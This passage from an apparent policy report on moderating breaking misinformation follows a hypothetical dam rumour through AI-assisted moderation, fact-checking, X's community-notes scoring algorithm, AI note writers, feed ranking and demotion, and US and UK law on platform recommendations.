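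A claim about breaking news is different because the evidence is outside the post and newer than the model. Nothing in the sentence "They opened the gates in secret last night" shows whether it is true, and a model that finished training months ago has no information about last night in Halvern. It could flag the accusation as sounding like a conspiracy theory, but water authorities do sometimes open gates at night, occasionally without telling anyone. The model could also reject a true report because it contradicts what was true during training.

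Precedents have the same weakness. A library might contain hundreds of posts that falsely claimed a dam had broken. If a dam in another town really does break, the first honest warnings will closely resemble those posts, and relying on the old cases will lead to their demotion. Similar hateful posts usually deserve similar decisions, but two almost identical factual claims can differ in truth because they refer to different days.

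Letting the model search the web helps once reliable reports exist. At three in the afternoon in Halvern, a search might find only copies of the rumour and a denial from the water authority, which is itself under suspicion. The most useful answer at that point would be "unconfirmed", and a company would need a rule for what the model should do when it reaches that answer. Even with access to current information, a model can misread it, as Gemini and Grok did when they attributed the photograph of the burial in Minab to other disasters.

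Language models are much more useful after a person has established the facts. Staff could then write an instruction such as, "The gates of the Halvern dam stayed closed last night. Flag posts that say otherwise, but not posts that deny the rumour or ask about it." Unlike claim matching, a model with this instruction can separate the rumour from denials of it. Models also make broad standards faster to apply. In the Bluesky test, Gemma 4 judged about 49 posts a minute with the full policy. At that rate it could check 10,000 posts about the dam in under three and a half hours, and ten copies could do it in about 20 minutes. Reviewers who spent five minutes on each post would need 833 hours.

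The same speed matters if the staff turn out to be wrong. Suppose the water authority admits the next day that it did open the gates. A company using policy-as-prompt can reverse the instruction at once and have the model find the posts it wrongly demoted. If the company had instead trained a classifier on the old answer, engineers would have to relabel the examples and retrain it, and the classifier would keep demoting accurate posts until they finished.

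## Fact-checks and community notes

A platform can show a correction under posts that spread the Halvern gates story even if none of its rules covers the story. A professional fact-checker can write the correction, or ordinary users can write one as a community note. Either way, the platform uses the same standing procedure for every narrative, so a new story causes no revision lag. Someone still has to notice the post and establish the facts, and enough other users have to approve a community note before the public can see it.

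### Professional fact-checking

In Meta's fact-checking programme, independent organisations choose posts from a queue, investigate the claims and rate them. According to the Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, published in March 2026, if the fact-checkers rate a post false, altered or partly false, Meta adds a notice and may demote the post, stop recommending it and refuse to run it as an advertisement. The author can contest the rating. Meta exempts opinions, politicians' speech and posts without a verifiable claim, such as version 5 of the Halvern rumour.

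Professional fact-checks take time to research. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) cites a study of the 2022 US midterm elections that found the median professional fact-check came out four days after a false narrative first appeared. Most posts have finished spreading by then.

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and let users write notes instead. *Fact-checking at a crossroads*, a study based on interviews with 29 fact-checkers, lists the usual justifications for such a change: fact-checkers cannot cover enough posts, they are allegedly biased, platforms act on too many of their ratings, and the public trusts them less than it did. Meta still pays fact-checkers in other countries but, according to media reports that the Board cites, renewed their contracts for 2026 with less money.

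The switch let people correct a wider range of posts but weakened the consequences of a correction. Users can propose notes on any public post, including opinions and posts by politicians, except advertisements. But when a post gets a note, Meta does not demote it, give its author a strike or reduce the author's income.

### How the software selects notes

Twitter, now X, began testing community notes in January 2021, and Meta built its own version on X's published code. Volunteers write short notes, usually with a link to a source, and other volunteers rate them. X counts a "helpful" rating as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0.

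If X simply showed the notes with the most votes, the larger political camp could decide what everyone sees. X therefore uses a bridging algorithm, which favours notes that people find helpful even though they usually disagree with one another. It predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + (f_u × f_n)

- μ is a baseline for all ratings.
- i_u is the generosity of the rater, since some people call nearly everything helpful.
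- i_n is the general helpfulness of the note.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. Their product is positive when both are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

The software estimates all these numbers together by finding the values that best reproduce the ratings people gave. It uses no data on anyone's party, but on X the scale closely matches left and right. A note appears publicly if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes some smaller checks.

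Suppose two people propose notes on the gates story in Halvern. The baseline μ is 0.3. Two raters, Ana and Ben, have average generosity (i_u = 0) and opposite viewpoints, 0.8 for Ana and −0.8 for Ben. All the numbers are invented.

| Note | i_n | f_n | Ana's predicted rating | Ben's predicted rating | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The gate log records no opening last night" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 + 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.88 | 0.3 + 0.5 − 0.08 = 0.72 | Yes |
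| "Another lie from the mayor's opponents" | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.48 = 0.88 | 0.3 + 0.1 − 0.48 = −0.08 | No |

Ana likes both notes equally. But the software attributes most of her liking for the insult to her politics, so her approval adds little to that note's helpfulness score.

The score also depends on how many people rate the note. X's method pulls every i_n toward zero, as if each note had started with about nine ratings that showed no support. If k is the number of ratings, and r is the average part of a rating that the baseline, the rater's generosity and the viewpoints do not explain, then:

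i_n = r × k / (k + 8.97)

For a note with an r of 0.6, ten ratings give a score of 0.6 × 10 / 18.97 = 0.32, which is too low for the note to appear. Twenty ratings give 0.6 × 20 / 28.97 = 0.41, which is high enough. The note needs 18 ratings to pass the threshold, and a slightly less popular note with an r of 0.5 needs 36.

Requiring a minimum number of ratings makes it harder for a few friends to push a note through, but it also holds back good notes that few people have seen. Laprevotte rebuilt the main scoring model and found 178,783 notes that were rated well enough to be approved but had too few ratings. Of the older notes in this group, 44% received no further ratings from established raters after their first day. Since late 2025, X has also used another model that can approve notes with fewer ratings.

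### What a note does to a post

Notes reduce sharing once they appear. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Slaughter and colleagues, which found that reposts fell by 46% and likes by 44% after X attached a note. Another study it cites found that spread fell by 62% on average and that the odds of the author deleting the post roughly doubled.

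These percentages cover only the period after a note appears, and notes often appear late. Research cited by Laprevotte found that notes historically became visible after about 80% of a post's engagement had happened. If a note cuts the remaining 20% of reposts by 46%, it prevents about 9% of all the reposts the post would have received. If the same note appeared after half the reposts, it would prevent 23%. This probably explains why other researchers found that introducing notes did little to reduce total engagement with misinformation on X, even though individual notes worked well.

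### How many notes appear

More than 90% of notes proposed on X never reach the public, according to *A deep dive into X's Community Notes*, the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas' analysis of 1.76 million notes written between January 2021 and March 2025. The share of English notes that X published fell from 9.5% in 2023 to 4.9% in early 2025. It has risen since, and in Laprevotte's data, which run from November 2025 to August 2026, X showed 91,670 (10.7%) of 857,256 notes. In September 2025, Meta reported that its own programme had published about 6% of notes.

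Low coverage is partly deliberate, and many of the proposed notes that never appear are wrong, unnecessary or duplicates of better ones. But a study cited by the Oversight Board found that 74% of misleading posts with an accurate proposed note never displayed it to users.

Political notes have the most trouble getting shown. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) examined 1.9 million notes, using data on political divisions in 13 countries, and attributed the problem to the system's design. Requiring agreement across camps will block many notes on the questions that divide them. For a note to be shown in Halvern, people who already distrust the water authority would have to rate it helpful even though it relies on the authority's own gate log.

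The riots after the 2024 Southport attack show how little community notes can contribute in an emergency. The Board cites an analysis of five prominent X accounts that spread false information at the time and drew more than 430 million views. Only one of the 1,060 posts they published at the height of the riots received a note. That total includes everything the accounts posted, so many of the posts may not have needed a note, but one note is very little for accounts with that record and audience.

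### Fifteen hours or 14 days

Published figures for the delay range from a few hours to two weeks, mostly because researchers start and stop the clock at different moments.

| Delay | Clock starts | Clock stops | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | Someone writes the note | First verdict, helpful or not | Median, September 2025 to March 2026 |
| 15 hours | Someone writes the note | First verdict, helpful or not | Time within which about three-quarters of verdicts arrive |
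| 19 hours | Someone publishes the post | The note appears | Median for German-language notes |
| 26 hours | Someone publishes the post | The note appears | Average, January 2021 to January 2025 |
| 14 days | Someone submits the note | "Definite" publication | Average, early 2025 |

The 6-hour and 15-hour figures come from *AI Writers on Community Notes* (Purnell, 2026), a study for the R Street Institute, an American think tank. They leave out the time before anyone writes a note and the large majority of notes that never get a verdict. The 19-hour figure, from the Institute for Democracy and Civil Society (2025), also covers only notes that eventually appeared.

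DDIA probably misinterprets its 14-day average as the time a note takes to go live. X recalculates a note's status as ratings arrive and locks it two weeks after the note is written. A note can therefore appear after six hours but not become final for 14 days. If DDIA measured the time until the lock, its average would be close to 14 days however quickly the notes appeared.

How much harm a note prevents depends mostly on how soon it appears after the post, and the average delay is about a day. Volunteers need several hours to write a note, and it takes several more for enough people from opposing camps to agree on it. Individual users usually recognize a misleading post much sooner. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) cites a study which found that 99.3% of misleading posts had received a debunking reply within two hours.

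Laprevotte tested a way to shorten the wait for agreement. Under this proposal, X would also publish a note once its ratings were stronger, on eight measures, than those of at least five previously published notes. Applied to past data, the rule would have added 39% more notes and published those that also appeared under the current system a median of 0.9 hours earlier. But it would also have made notes easier to manipulate. Five established accounts working together could have got 17.7% of the notes they targeted published, compared with 4.0% under the current system, although blocking a note would have become harder.

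### AI note writers

X accepted the first AI note writer in September 2025. Outside developers can build these writers. X sends them posts that users have questioned, either by requesting a note or by asking the chatbot Grok whether the post is true. The AI searches for evidence and drafts a note, which X labels as AI-generated. Human volunteers rate the note like any other, and it appears under the post only if they approve it.

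AI quickly came to write a large share of community notes. From September 2025 to March 2026, it produced 7.4% of all notes and 13.9% of those that X showed, according to Purnell. By June 2026, one AI system, X's own Community Writer, was producing 41% of proposed notes and 52% of shown ones. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme for X, also report that the number of notes shown each day had grown by 86% about a year after AI began writing them.

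AI-written notes often cover posts that people had not addressed. In June, 42% of the posts with a published note had no human-written proposal. Some volunteers may have skipped posts because an AI had already dealt with them, but Purnell found that people were writing about as many notes as before. Human writers are still needed, since 30% of the posts with a published note had no AI proposal.

AI writers can respond within minutes, but they usually take longer because they have to wait until X puts a post on one of its lists. The fastest tenth of posts reach the widest list within nine minutes of publication, but the median post takes about three hours, by which time a typical post on X has already had more than half its views. The Community Writer still published the earliest surviving note on 60% of the posts for which it and another writer had both proposed one.

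Two studies point in opposite directions on the quality of AI notes. Purnell found that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer on X for three months and found that X showed 13.07% of its notes, compared with 18.02% of the human notes on the same posts. Purnell compared all notes on all posts, but AI writers work only on posts that users have already questioned, which may be easier to correct. Li and Bakker avoided that problem by comparing notes on the same posts, but their AI notes usually arrived after the human ones and received a median of 22 ratings instead of 51, which lowers the score under X's formula.

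To remove that disadvantage, Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only raters who had judged every note on a post. The AI notes then scored slightly higher, 0.21 against 0.18. On average, raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all preferred the AI notes, though the advantage was smallest on the right. The advantage was also small or absent for posts about AI-generated content, so these tools may help least with the fakes that made many people want faster corrections.

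Raters can mark an inaccurate note as helpful, and AI writers make some odd mistakes. CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) describes a bot that wrote as if Donald Trump's presidency had ended in 2021. Another bot drafted a note wrongly dating an MSNBC video of a Boston protest to 2017. Volunteers never approved that note, but screenshots of it circulated, and Senator Ted Cruz repeated the error in a post he later deleted. Raters more often complain that an AI note is unnecessary, which was the reason they gave for half of their "not helpful" ratings. In some of those cases, the AI had corrected a joke.

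Writing notes faster does not shorten the wait for human ratings. In Purnell's data, the median time to a verdict was 6.0 hours for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Purnell estimates that 7,040 AI notes lacked ratings, and that about 6,200 of them would have succeeded if enough people had rated them. This assumes the neglected notes were as good as the rated ones. To save volunteers' time, the Community Writer deletes notes that get poor early ratings. In June, its notes used only 22% of all ratings but made up 52% of the notes shown.

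Purnell would go further and let AI raters make a preliminary assessment. This could save hours, but if AI judgements counted toward publishing a note, readers could no longer assume that people with different views had agreed on it.

R Street's study also argues that the United States should avoid European-style rules on moderation and keep Section 230, the law that protects platforms from most liability for what users post. Purnell's counts come from X's public data, so other researchers can check them. But the counts compare AI notes with human notes on one platform, so they are weak evidence about whether European regulation works better or worse.

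### Taking notes to other countries

Meta asked the Oversight Board which countries it should leave out if it extended community notes beyond the United States. The Board neither endorsed nor opposed the expansion, but its March 2026 advice would exclude or delay a good many places:

- Meta should leave out repressive countries until it has shown that it can protect the anonymity of people who write and rate notes.
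- It should not introduce notes in countries in crisis or prolonged conflict.
- It should at first omit countries with a history of large disinformation networks, and those where people have persistent trouble getting online.
- It should not launch before or during a major election if its safeguards are too weak for the risks there.
- It should wait where it cannot support the languages people use.

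The Board also advised extreme caution in countries with several overlapping divisions, because X's scoring formula gives each rater one position on one scale. In a country divided by religion, language and caste, that scale may capture only one of the divisions, or something trivial such as opinions about a football star. Two rival groups could then agree on a note that insults a third group they both dislike, and the software would treat their agreement as a sign of quality.

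Most of the evidence behind this advice comes from X, because Meta had given the Board only a few confidential figures about its own notes. Meta also said it had no plan for adapting or suspending notes during a crisis. It does not intend to admit AI note writers, though people may use AI to help draft notes they submit themselves. Excluding AI writers avoids some of X's problems but gives up the extra coverage they provide.

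### The case for a mixed system

Many fact-checkers like the idea of community notes but object to using them as a replacement for professional fact-checking. One fact-checker interviewed for *Fact-checking at a crossroads* called notes "a good idea that has been badly implemented". The study proposes a system in which AI would sort incoming posts, volunteers would add quick context to simple cases, such as an old photograph with a new caption, and professionals would investigate complicated or dangerous claims. Fact-checkers have a financial interest in this system, since platforms would pay them for their work.

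Fact-checkers still have a good argument, because the volunteers who write community notes rely on their work. Studies cited by the Board found that fact-checking organisations are among the sources that notes cite most often. A volunteer in Halvern can link to an investigation of the gates in a minute, but is unlikely to spend a day getting the log from the water authority. If platforms stop funding such investigations, volunteers will have less to cite.

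The European Fact-Checking Standards Network suggested a "fast lane" for certified fact-checkers, in which a platform might approve their notes automatically or give their ratings more weight. Automatic approval would remove the wait for ratings, but it would also revive the complaint that a small group of professionals decides what counts as true, which led Meta to drop fact-checkers. As a compromise, a platform could show a fact-checker's note at once, marked as provisional, and remove it if raters from both sides reject it.

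Research has found that people consider community notes more trustworthy than warnings that merely flag a post as misleading, probably because a note explains what is wrong. A fact-checker's label could do that too, so the research only partly supports the claim by defenders of notes that people trust them more.

A better argument for community notes is that they depend less on a company's judgement. A mistaken note leaves the post up, whereas Facebook removed posts under its ban on calling COVID-19 man-made. On X, anyone with the technical skill can also download the ratings and code to see why a note appeared. X still sets the threshold for showing a note and decides which posts AI writers see, and it now runs the system that writes half the published notes. But outsiders can measure the effects of those choices, as Laprevotte and Purnell did. Meta has said it will publish similar data.

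## Removal, labels or reduced recommendation, and who answers for the choice

Meta does not demote a post when it gets a community note, so Facebook could keep recommending the Halvern gates story to new people with the correction underneath. The company could instead remove the story, or leave it up and recommend it less. Removal is hard to justify before anyone has checked the gates. Reduced recommendation does less damage if the story turns out to be true, so a company can use it earlier, but the author may never find out about it.

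The choice has also led to a dispute about who is responsible. A resident wrote the gates story but did not decide to show it to 50,000 strangers. Critics of the platforms think the company should answer for that decision.

### How a ranking score works

A feed has room for only a few of the posts a person could see. The recommender system predicts how likely that person is to react to each post in different ways, such as liking it or replying to it. It multiplies each probability by a weight the company has chosen, adds up the results, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top. *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), a report by British MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, notes that X published part of its code in March 2023. In the weights X released that spring, a predicted reply counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

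Suppose the Halvern platform weights a like at 1, a comment at 10 and a share at 20. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a comment | Chance of a share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "They opened the gates in secret" | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.45 |
| The water authority's denial | 10% | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.04 = 0.19 |

People are twice as likely to like the denial, but the accusation scores higher because it starts arguments. The software's scoring has no term for whether a story is true, so false stories get no advantage for being false.

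To demote a post, the platform multiplies its score by a factor between 0 and 1. A factor of 0.5 would cut the accusation's score to 0.225, still above the denial's. The effect on its reach depends on the scores of competing posts. Suppose 10,000 people could see the post, and a fifth of the remaining viewers stop scrolling at each place in the feed. On a busy evening, the top ten rival posts score 0.40, 0.32, 0.26, 0.21, 0.19, 0.15, 0.12, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05. On a quiet evening, the top five score 0.19, 0.14, 0.08, 0.06 and 0.04.

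| Demotion factor | Score | Busy feed | Quiet feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 1st place, 10,000 viewers | 1st place, 10,000 viewers |
| 0.5 | 0.225 | 4th place, 5,120 viewers | 1st place, 10,000 viewers |
| 0.2 | 0.09 | 9th place, 1,678 viewers | 3rd place, 6,400 viewers |
| 0.1 | 0.045 | 11th place, 1,074 viewers | 5th place, 4,096 viewers |

The same demotion factor can halve a post's audience in one feed and have no effect in another. A company that says it demotes false posts "by 50%" has therefore revealed very little about how much their audience shrank, and an auditor should ask how many views the posts lost.

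The effect of demotion also compounds as people repost. In Schneider and Rizoiu's model, a post with an n∗ of 0.75 directly prompts 0.75 further posts on average, which leads to four posts in all, including the original. If demotion halves the audience of every post, and sharing falls in proportion, n∗ drops to 0.375 and the total falls to 1 / (1 − 0.375) = 1.6 posts. Each has half the viewers, so total views fall by 80%. If the platform demotes only the original and misses the copies, total views fall by 50%.

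### What recommender systems amplify

Outsiders can rarely inspect a recommender system directly. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked several companies for high-level descriptions of theirs and received none it considered adequate. TikTok said some details were commercially confidential and could help people get around its protections. Researchers mostly have to compare what a system shows people with what those people would have seen otherwise.

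In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts Twitter's algorithm chose for each user with the newest posts from the accounts that user followed. The algorithm favoured emotional posts that attacked the other political side, and users did not prefer the political posts it picked for them. This supports the claim that ranking by engagement rewards hostility, though the study did not test whether the posts were true.

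The results of an experiment on Facebook and Instagram seem to conflict with this. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. Those users saw more content from untrustworthy sources than users who kept the normal algorithm, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

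Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Facebook had made temporary emergency changes to its feed after the election to slow false stories about voter fraud. The changes reduced misinformation in the normal feed during the experiment, which made the algorithm look better than it usually was. The episode is better evidence that a company can reduce misinformation through ranking when it decides to than that Facebook's algorithm normally does so.

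Outside researchers have also tried reordering feeds. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to rearrange the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Moving posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes further down made people feel about two points warmer toward the other party on a 100-point scale. The effect was small, but the test was short and limited to one app. The experiment concerned hostility, which a model can detect from the post itself, so it doesn't show that software could find and demote false claims equally well.

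### How AI labels affect belief

Even an accurate label, which may seem gentler than demotion, can mislead readers. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label lowered people's ratings of a headline's accuracy and their willingness to share it, whether or not the headline was true. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. People apparently assumed that an AI had written the whole story without supervision.

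An AI label therefore works as a weak warning on everything that carries it. It would slightly reduce belief in Halvern's fake newsreader, but also in the water authority's animation of how the gates work. The experiment used written headlines, so a label on a convincing video could have a larger or smaller effect.

Labels may also change how people see posts without them. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook, Bear and colleagues attached warnings to some false headlines and found that people then considered the unmarked false ones more accurate. Readers could reasonably suppose that someone had checked those and found nothing wrong. The warnings concerned falsehood rather than AI, so AI labels may not have the same effect. If they do, unlabelled deepfakes would seem more credible, and Rijsbosch and colleagues found the platform's label on only a third of the deepfakes already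 in circulation. Version 1 of the Halvern rumour, the old flood video, would also seem more credible, because it correctly has no AI label.

In December 2026, Meta stopped recommending realistic AI content that lacks a label, so its labels now affect how many people see a post as well as whether they believe it. The Oversight Board had asked Meta in September to be more transparent about when it applies labels. Without figures on this, nobody outside the company can tell how often an honest creator loses an audience by mistake.

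### Two views of promotion

People who want platforms to answer for recommendations argue that promotion is the company's own act, because its software selects who sees a user's post, for the company's profit. The British MPs concluded that such services are "not merely platforms but curators of content". Limiting promotion also appeals because a company can do it without ruling on the truth of every claim, so it could act against the gates story at three in the afternoon.

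That second argument is only partly right. A company can slow every fast-growing post about a named danger, or turn off suggestions from strangers for a day, without judging whether any post is true. But those measures affect accurate posts as much as false ones. To demote only the false ones, the company has to decide which they are, which again means waiting for a fact-check.

Defenders of the platforms reply that choosing what to show people is editorial judgement, like choosing a newspaper's front page. *Section 230 Protects Platforms from Liability for Recommendation Algorithms*, a statement from the American think tank TechFreedom, describes engaging presentation as "part and parcel of publishing" and argues that a website should not lose legal protection for becoming too good at it. The front-page comparison is weaker for a feed that responds only to clicks, because no editor has expressed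 a view about anything in it. It fits demotion fairly well, because the company has decided that a certain kind of post deserves a smaller audience.

They also warn that liability would make companies suppress lawful speech. Suppose recommending a disputed post earns a platform $10 and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $50 million judgment. The expected loss is $50, so the company has a financial reason to stop recommending the post, even if it is almost certainly accurate. The public would then lose accurate information, but the company would not bear that loss. This is a strong objection to liability for individual posts. It is weaker against procedural duties, such as reading complaints or publishing what the ranking system rewards, because a company could not meet them by dropping controversial posts.

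A separate complaint is that demotion is secret. A resident whose warning about water in the street is removed by Facebook knows and can appeal, while a resident whose warning is demoted sees only that 40 people read it and may conclude that nobody cared. This is a good reason to tell people when their posts are demoted, but a weak reason to prefer removal.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

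Two American laws are relevant to platforms' recommendations. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. The First Amendment protects speech, including that of companies, from government interference.

The Ninth Circuit's *Doe 1 v. Meta Platforms* (2026) sets out the test that courts on the American west coast use to apply Section 230. A platform is immune if it is an online service, the lawsuit treats it as the publisher or speaker of some information, and somebody else provided that information. A driver who crashed while fleeing Halvern could therefore sue the person who invented the story, but not the platform for hosting it. The dispute is whether recommending the story also counts as publishing somebody else's information.

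In 2023, the Supreme Court declined to answer the question in *Gonzalez v. Google*, a case about recommended videos from the terrorist group ISIS. A year later it decided *Moody v. NetChoice*, about laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Court said that the First Amendment protects the expressive choices platforms make when they use their own standards to decide which posts a feed displays and in what order. It expressly did not rule on feeds that respond solely to users' behaviour. Calvert (2026) explains in *The First Amendment, Algorithms, and Section 230* that the majority never addressed Section 230.

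*Moody* gives a company good grounds to demote misinformation under its own rules and would make it hard for a state to forbid this. It would probably also make an American law that ordered platforms to demote lawful posts harder to defend in court.

But this apparent victory for the platforms soon led to one of them losing its immunity. Nylah Anderson, aged ten, died after TikTok recommended videos of a "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves, and her mother sued. In 2022 a trial judge dismissed the case because he regarded algorithms as "tools" of publishing, according to the Federalist Society's *Let the Algorithm Speak*. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed him in August 2024. Insurance Journal's *TikTok Must Face Lawsuit Over 10-Year-Old Girl’s Death, Appeals Court Rules* (2024) quotes Judge Shwartz as calling TikTok's recommendations "its own first-party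 speech".

The reasoning in *Anderson v. TikTok* has three steps:

1. Section 230 covers only information that somebody else provided.
2. According to *Moody*, a platform that curates a feed is expressing itself.
3. A recommendation is therefore the platform's own information, and Section 230 does not cover it.

The third step is the problem. Techdirt's *The Third Circuit's Section 230 Decision In Anderson v. TikTok* points out that a platform's decision to host a post at all is also protected expression. By the same logic, Section 230 would not cover hosting either, and little of the law would remain. Calvert adds that a company's right to arrange other people's posts does not make any of those posts its own speech. Even some who welcomed the result disliked the argument. McBrien (2024), in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, thought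 the court should have relied on a careful reading of Section 230 instead.

### Rulings since Anderson

The American case closest to misinformation is *Doe v. Meta*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 28 April 2026. Two Rohingya women sued over the violence that drove their people from Myanmar, seeking at least $150 billion for themselves and others. They alleged that Facebook's 2009 algorithm rewarded people for posting hatred by boosting whatever got reactions. The court illustrated the theory with two posts by the same user, a recipe for fish curry and a false story about a Rohingya conspiracy. The false story gets more comments, so the algorithm shows it to more people, and the user learns to stop posting recipes.

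Meta won because, under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions, matching users with content is publishing, even when users have not asked for that content. The algorithm was also neutral, in that it treated anti-Rohingya posts like any others that drew the same response. The plaintiffs argued that this neutrality was dangerous, but they could not win on that argument under the precedents.

All three judges joined that result, and all three wrote or signed opinions saying the precedents had stretched Section 230 too far. Judge Berzon, joined by Judge Fletcher, would protect decisions to publish, withdraw or alter a post, but not decisions to recommend it. In her view, a recommendation carries a message from the platform itself. She agreed with *Anderson*, but her narrower definition of publishing avoids its worst problem, because hosting would stay protected. Judge Nelson would keep protection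 for simple algorithms like the one in this case. Forster, Parker and colleagues (2026), lawyers who analysed the opinions, conclude that both approaches would leave modern personalised feeds unprotected. The plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, and Meta opposed this in June, according to *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling* (Curley, 2026).

Neither approach fits demotion well. If a court protects platforms for removing posts but not for promoting them, a platform could find it legally safer to remove a post than to rank it lower in a feed. A law meant to discourage reckless promotion would then encourage removal, which is harsher than demotion.

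*Doe* also left open another route to accountability. The plaintiffs said that Facebook let people post in Burmese but offered its reporting tool only in English. The court did not decide that point because the plaintiffs had barely argued it, but it had already held in a 2025 case against Twitter that Section 230 does not block every claim about a faulty reporting system. Such a claim depends on whether people could complain, not whether a given post was false, so it puts less pressure on a company to suppress speech.

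A New York appeals court reached a different kind of answer in 2025, when it dismissed claims against social media companies over a mass shooting in Buffalo. In May 2022 a white gunman who had absorbed racist conspiracy theories online killed ten Black people at a supermarket there. Survivors and relatives argued that the companies had designed addictive products that helped radicalise him. The court held that both Section 230 and the First Amendment protected the recommendations (Cahill, *N.Y. Appellate Court Holds That Section 230 and First Amendment Protect*, 2025).

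Peltz (2026), in *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*, reports that New York's highest court upheld the dismissal of the families' claims by four votes to three on 23 November 2026. For Meta, Alphabet and Reddit, the court held that the killer's actions were so extraordinary that they broke the chain of cause and effect, and it did not rely on Section 230. Goldman (2026), in *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*, explains that the majority limited this reasoning to cases where the platform's features harmed the attacker rather than the plaintiffs directly. Judge Halligan, who supplied the fourth vote, agreed with the dissenters that the families had properly alleged an addictive design.

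That limit matters because misinformation usually causes harm through somebody else's decision. For example, a rioter who believes a false story may attack a person who never saw it. The New York ruling makes it hard for that victim to sue the platform. The ruling is less of an obstacle for a user who is injured after following false medical advice, although that user would still have to overcome Section 230.

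Other recent decisions have made lawsuits harder to end early:

- In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit dismissed an appeal by Meta in cases about compulsive use by children. A company that loses a Section 230 argument at the start must now usually wait until the end of the case to appeal. Cope (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, warns that this will mean long and expensive lawsuits for services of every size.
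- In the same month a federal court in San Jose refused requests from several large technology companies. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is highly critical, summarises the ruling as protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it.
- A Los Angeles jury found against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict because she was addicted to other people's content, according to Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*.

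None of these decisions holds a platform liable for recommending a lawful falsehood. A plaintiff who gets past Section 230 must still show that the company broke a legal duty and that the breach caused the harm. For now, an American platform faces little legal risk whether it demotes or promotes the gates story. But the Third and Ninth Circuits disagree about recommendations, and the Supreme Court may eventually have to settle the disagreement.

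### The British committee's proposal

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened its inquiry after the riots that followed the Southport murders. In its report, published in July 2025, the committee argued that companies which make money from engagement have a reason to amplify harmful content whether or not it is true. The companies answered that such content drives advertisers away and that they design their systems to reduce it. The MPs admitted that the extent of amplification was hard to measure because of secrecy and the difficulty of linking a recommendation to a harm.

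Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers content that is illegal or harmful to children, and most of the false stories about Southport were neither. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that fully enforcing the Act would have made little difference. The Act did make it an offence to send a message that the sender knows is false, with intent to cause harm. But a Halvern resident who believes the gates story would not commit this offence by sharing it, and Ofcom, the regulator, said the offence would not be easy for companies to identify.

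The committee's main proposals on recommendation were:

- Independent researchers should study how far recommender systems spread harmful content, with full access to the systems.
- If they find significant harm, companies should publish what they will do about it. Ofcom could fine those that fail to comply £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.
- Platforms should have to demote fact-checked misleading content, and content that cites unreliable sources, where it could cause significant harm.
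- Users should be able to delete the data that a recommender system holds about them.

Doing the research before imposing the fines is sensible, given how little anyone outside the companies knows. The duty to demote is less convincing for fast-moving stories because it would start only after a fact-check, and the median fact-check in the 2022 US midterms came four days after the narrative appeared. Demoting "unreliable sources" would work sooner, but somebody would have to keep a list of them, and the same committee said that neither governments nor companies should be arbiters of truth.

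The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published replies from the government and Ofcom on 17 October 2025. The law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), says that the government and Ofcom agreed with many of the conclusions but rejected several recommendations. The government declined to pass new legislation for generative AI platforms because it considered them already covered, although Ofcom had told the MPs that the legal position was "not entirely clear". The government promised only to keep the advertising incentives under review. PoliticsHome's *More Southport Style Attacks Without Action On Misinformation, Warns Committee* reports that the MPs then called the government "complacent". In May 2026 they asked it to reconsider.

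### Demotion while someone checks the claim

An emergency rule like the one for Halvern would demote disputed posts for up to 24 hours while somebody investigates. Schneider and Rizoiu's formula gives a rough estimate of how much time this gains. The table is based on their values for #climatescam and three assumptions: the platform finds every descendant, halving a post's audience halves its reposts, and people do not make up the missed reposts later. Times are counted from each post's own publication.

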